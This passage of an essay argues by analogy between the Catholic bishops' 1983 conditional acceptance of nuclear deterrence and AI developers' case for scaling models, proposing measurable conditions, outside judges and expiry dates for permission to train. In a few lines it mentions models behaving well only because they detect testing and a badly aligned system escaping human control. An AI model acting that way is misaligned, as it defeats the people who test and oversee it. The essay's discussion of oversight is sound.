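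The American bishops have not applied their 1983 reasoning to AI either. AP's *US Catholic bishops new AI task force urges regulation, worker protections* reports that at their November 2026 meeting they heard from a task force that will lobby for "clear guardrails". They also decided not to invest in companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity. Angelus News' *Young adults, AI, migrants, racial justice and updated pro-life plan* reports that Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, who leads the task force, acknowledged that even some bishops fear AI could threaten humanity's existence. He cited *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on industrial workers, as the precedent.

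Others borrow deterrence but leave out the moral judgment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promotes a strategy for advanced AI built on "deterrence, nonproliferation, and competition", in which governments would discourage one another's most dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them. The strategy covers how states should behave but does not address when people may accept a danger in order to end it.

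The point-by-point comparison that follows is therefore an original argument by analogy, and neither Leo, the bishops nor any AI company has endorsed it.

### An existing arsenal and a new missile

In 1983 the bishops accepted an arsenal that already existed, but they were much stricter about additions to it.

The AI models people already use are the closest counterpart to the existing arsenal, while training a larger model is more like building a new missile. The relevant paragraphs for a developer seeking support in the letter are therefore those that bear on the MX, where the bishops offer much less support than in paragraph 186.

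The bishops accepted deterrence largely because they feared what would happen if the United States gave up its weapons. By contrast, a company that decides not to train a model gives up nothing it already has. It can still argue that somebody else will train the model, and that argument needs separate treatment.

### What scaling is for

The bishops accepted deterrence only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. AI developers scale up their models to study the dangers of advanced models, influence their rivals, help cure diseases, make money and, in some cases, keep their country ahead. Someone who accepts scaling only because it leads to safety accepts a small part of the developers' reasons for it.

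If a company spends 95 per cent of a new model's computing time on customers and 5 per cent on research into the model's faults, it can say that the customers pay for the research. That may be true, but a company could say the same of any profitable product. The defence of the MX missile as a bargaining chip had the same weakness, since it could be made for any new weapon.

A stricter test compares the company's conduct with what it would do if safety were its only aim. It would then probably keep some models in the laboratory, tell its rivals how to avoid accidents, and delay a new model while the old one still had serious unexplained faults. If it never does any of these things, it is scaling for reasons other than safety.

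The developer can fairly reply that its other reasons are good ones, since AI may help cure people and nuclear weapons never have. The bishops limited deterrence to a single purpose because they could see hardly any decent use for nuclear weapons, so it would be unreasonable to hold AI to the same limit. But then the developer has to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers under the ordinary rule of proportionality, and it cannot count safety among those benefits without showing that developing AI leads to safety.

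### How much is enough

Under the standard of sufficiency, a country can ignore the extra warheads its rival builds, but a company has to keep up with its rivals if its case for scaling depends on staying near the front.

If three companies each double the computing power they use for training every year, after three years each uses eight times as much, but their relative positions are the same. None has gained influence, and all three have more powerful and possibly more dangerous models. In this case scaling looks much more like the arms race the bishops condemned than the deterrent they accepted.

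The idea of sufficiency fits the argument that safety researchers need advanced models. A model is sufficient for research if it shows the faults researchers want to understand. If researchers can learn as much from today's models as Amodei believes, those models are sufficient for now, and only the argument from competition requires building the next one.

The bishops repeated the Church's view that the arms race is a danger, an act of aggression against the poor, and a folly that does not provide the security it promises. AI developers say that scaling is dangerous too. The charge about the poor is harder to make against scaling, since money spent on a larger model may produce a medicine, while the ten-thousandth warhead benefited nobody. The charge of folly applies only if scaling fails to make AI safer.

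### Whether each model is a step toward safety

The bishops could at least describe their goal, which was fewer weapons and eventually none. A government that met their condition would have had a smaller arsenal each year, and an outsider could have checked this by counting the weapons.

With scaling, a developer's models become more powerful every year whether or not it keeps its promise, so nobody can tell from their power whether it has. An observer would have to find out whether people's understanding and control of the models were growing faster than the models' abilities.

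Suppose a company knows of ten kinds of dangerous behaviour and can reliably detect all of them in this year's model. Next year's model is more capable and shows two new kinds. The company learns to detect both, but its old methods now catch only seven of the original ten. It could truthfully announce two advances in safety research, although it now detects only nine of the twelve kinds it knows about, down from ten of ten.

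Even this test misses dangers that nobody has thought to look for. A model may also behave well only because it can detect that it is being tested. Developers would be easier to believe if, before training a model, they wrote down what they expected to learn from it and what result would show that it had been a step in the wrong direction. If a company trained five generations of models without reporting such a result, it probably was not looking for one, though it might have been very lucky.

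It is also unclear how much larger models have contributed to safety research, just as it was unclear how much deterrence contributed to the arms cuts of the 1990s. The research might have advanced just as far on smaller models.

### Using AI, measuring it and judging it

Deterrence succeeds only if nobody fires the weapons, but companies build AI to be used, and millions of people use it every day. This gives developers an advantage, because they see many small failures and can correct them, whereas the bishops had to judge a nuclear war that had never happened. The size of this advantage depends on whether a catastrophe would resemble the small failures. Daily use also makes stopping harder each year, as hospitals, schools and businesses come to rely on the models.

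Safety is much harder to measure than an arsenal, which outsiders can count fairly closely. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) complains that governments have never agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, so companies and AI safety groups argue for their own limits. It contrasts this with nuclear systems, which have had accepted limits since the Cold War.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying from cancer. If 2,000 people in a district would die of cancer anyway, the goal would allow up to two more deaths. *Taking control* (2023) offers this goal as a model for AI. But no government ever published a tolerable yearly chance of nuclear war, and the bishops accepted deterrence without one. AI scaling resembles the deterrent much more than the reactor in this respect.

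The two judgments also come from people in very different positions. The bishops had no commercial stake in nuclear missiles, but they had to take officials' word for what was in the war plans. AI developers know their own models better than anyone else does, but they lose money if they find them too dangerous. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who spoke at the presentation of Leo's encyclical, acknowledged this problem. *‘AI needs to be disarmed’* reports that he asked for help from people "beyond the incentives" of the market who could see what insiders cannot.

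### Intending harm and imposing risk

The hardest moral objection to deterrence is that a government deters by being ready to do something terrible. That objection has almost no counterpart in AI scaling, because a developer does not threaten anyone with catastrophe to make AI safe and would be glad if all the dangers of AI disappeared.

This makes conditional acceptance easier to defend for scaling than it was for deterrence. If the only wrong in question is a risk, it matters whether the risk is shrinking and how long it will last.

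In the unsafe dam example, the engineers were lowering the water. Scaling is more like raising the water while strengthening the wall. The engineers may be right that they can learn about the wall only by putting it under pressure. But the people below are entitled to ask who gave permission, and hardly anyone outside the industry has been asked for it.

In paragraph 117 Leo warns of "necessary sacrifices" that people justify in the name of progress and impose on the most vulnerable. He is writing about attempts to improve or surpass the human species, so applying the phrase to accidents stretches its meaning slightly.

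If a developer believes there is a 1 per cent chance that its work will kill all eight billion people alive, it is accepting 80 million deaths on average. Very few of the eight billion have agreed to the risk.

The developer's best answer is that delay also leads to deaths. Roughly 60 million people die every year, and if advanced AI could prevent one death in a hundred, waiting a year would mean 600,000 more deaths. That is a serious loss. But by the same arithmetic, a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by one in ten thousand, which would save 800,000 lives on average. Anyone who uses this argument against delay therefore has to believe either that the danger is tiny or that waiting would do almost nothing to reduce it.

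### Whether stopping alone is more dangerous

Anthropic's case against pausing unilaterally resembles the rule Bernardin's committee applied in 1988, that abandoning deterrence must not make the world more dangerous, but the argument is weaker for a company than it was for a country.

A country that gives up its deterrent exposes its people to an armed rival, but a company that stops training models does not expose anybody to attack, because its model was not holding a careless rival's model in check. The company loses influence, along with customers who may move to a less careful firm. The nearest thing to deterrence is defence against hacking, where people may need a strong model to find weaknesses before an attacker does. That supports giving defenders a strong model, but it is a poor reason to sell ever stronger models to everybody.

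A pause in training is also easy to reverse. OpenAI resumed training after an 11-day halt, whereas a country might need years to replace a scrapped missile. A pause would therefore work well as one of the independent initiatives that the bishops recommended. Anthropic's postponement of its next model comes close to such an initiative, though the company tied the length of the delay to its own readiness rather than to its rivals' actions.

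Nobody could order the United States and the Soviet Union to disarm together, but Congress could stop every American AI company on the same day. It could not stop China's companies, though, and a government that fell far behind in AI might be exposed in much the same way as a disarmed country. This is the best version of the argument against stopping alone.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that racing is safer. If states deter one another from building advanced AI, the risk of military escalation rises, but it also rises if they race. Deterrence would work only if all the governments believed that the others would act, and someone may always fail to understand that they would. The Second Vatican Council faced the same two bad choices. Its answer, quoted in Commonweal, was to disarm "not unilaterally indeed, but proceeding at an equal pace according to agreement", with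 workable safeguards. The equivalent for AI would be an American law followed by an agreement with China.

A company that says it would prefer nobody to build such models, but that others will, is asking people to tolerate scaling rather than accept it. Grisez's objection to Krol, that a person can tolerate other people's wrongs but not his own, then applies. The company can answer the objection only by showing that building its own next model is not wrong, whatever its rivals do.

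### The best case on each side

Defenders of conditional scaling can point to how quickly developers reacted in 2026. Between August and November they stopped training twice, withheld one model and postponed another. Most of these halts followed incidents rather than written conditions, but the developers did stop, and they could do so because they owned the models. The bishops took five years to complete their first review, and nothing suggests that any government cancelled a weapon because of it.

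People who refuse the bargain can point to what happened to the bishops' condition. It seemed to be met for about a decade and then stopped being met, but the American bishops' conference still has not withdrawn its acceptance. Archbishop Wester writes in The Catholic Sun's *Catholic Teaching Regarding Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the "step" toward disarmament has become "a stumbling block". Catholics have been able to argue about deterrence for decades because it has not yet failed. There may not be as much time to argue about AI, because if a badly aligned system escaped human control even once, there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

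The refusers have the stronger case on the most powerful future systems, while the defenders have it on models whose failures people can survive and learn from. Nobody knows in advance where the line between the two kinds falls, which is a reason to write the condition before anyone reaches it.

### What would make a condition on scaling bind

The letter's weaknesses suggest what a better condition would contain.

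| Part | The bishops on deterrence, 1983 | What a condition on scaling would need |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Criteria for new weapons, but only "resolute determination" on disarmament as a whole | Expected results written down before training, including one that would count as failure |
| Date | None | A trigger tied to capability, and a calendar date on which permission runs out |
| Judge | Nobody named | Outsiders with full access, no stake in the company and the power to refuse |
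| Consequence | None stated | Steps fixed in advance, starting with the next training run |

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes an "if-then commitment", which covers part of this. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. The commitment is precise, but a developer may discover the ability only after training the model.

*Taking control* proposes a stricter rule, under which developers would have to give positive evidence that a model was safe before training it with more than a set amount of computing power. It concedes that experts in 2023 did not know how to provide such evidence. If they still do not, the rule amounts to a halt on such training, and its supporters should say so.

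A limit on computing power is the closest equivalent to counting warheads, because outsiders can count chips and measure electricity. But just as warhead totals don't reflect improvements in accuracy, a limit on computing power doesn't account for better algorithms that get more out of the same machines, so the judge would have to lower the limit from time to time.

The bishops' acceptance lasted partly because somebody had to act to end it. If permission to scale instead expired every year unless the judge renewed it, the developer would have to make the case for continuing. Inconclusive tests, like those that left Anthropic unsure whether its models could help people make biological weapons, would then count against continuing. The developer must also have no power to rewrite the terms, whereas Anthropic's board can rewrite its policy.

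The consequence of breaking a condition should be small enough that a judge will impose it. Bernardin's committee thought condemnation too drastic, and a judge who can only shut a company down will probably hesitate as well. Refusing a company its next, larger training run while leaving its existing models in service would take nothing away from the people who use them. The bishops now have a modest consequence in their investment rules, although "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person" is a vague test for when to apply it.

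A company should not be able to cite a careless competitor as evidence that it has met the condition. The judge should decide first whether the company has met it, and only then whether stopping alone would be wise. The judge might find that the company had failed and still advise it to continue for six months while the government sought an agreement with its rivals. The judge would then be tolerating the company's scaling for a stated reason and until a stated date, and the company could no longer say that anyone had accepted it.
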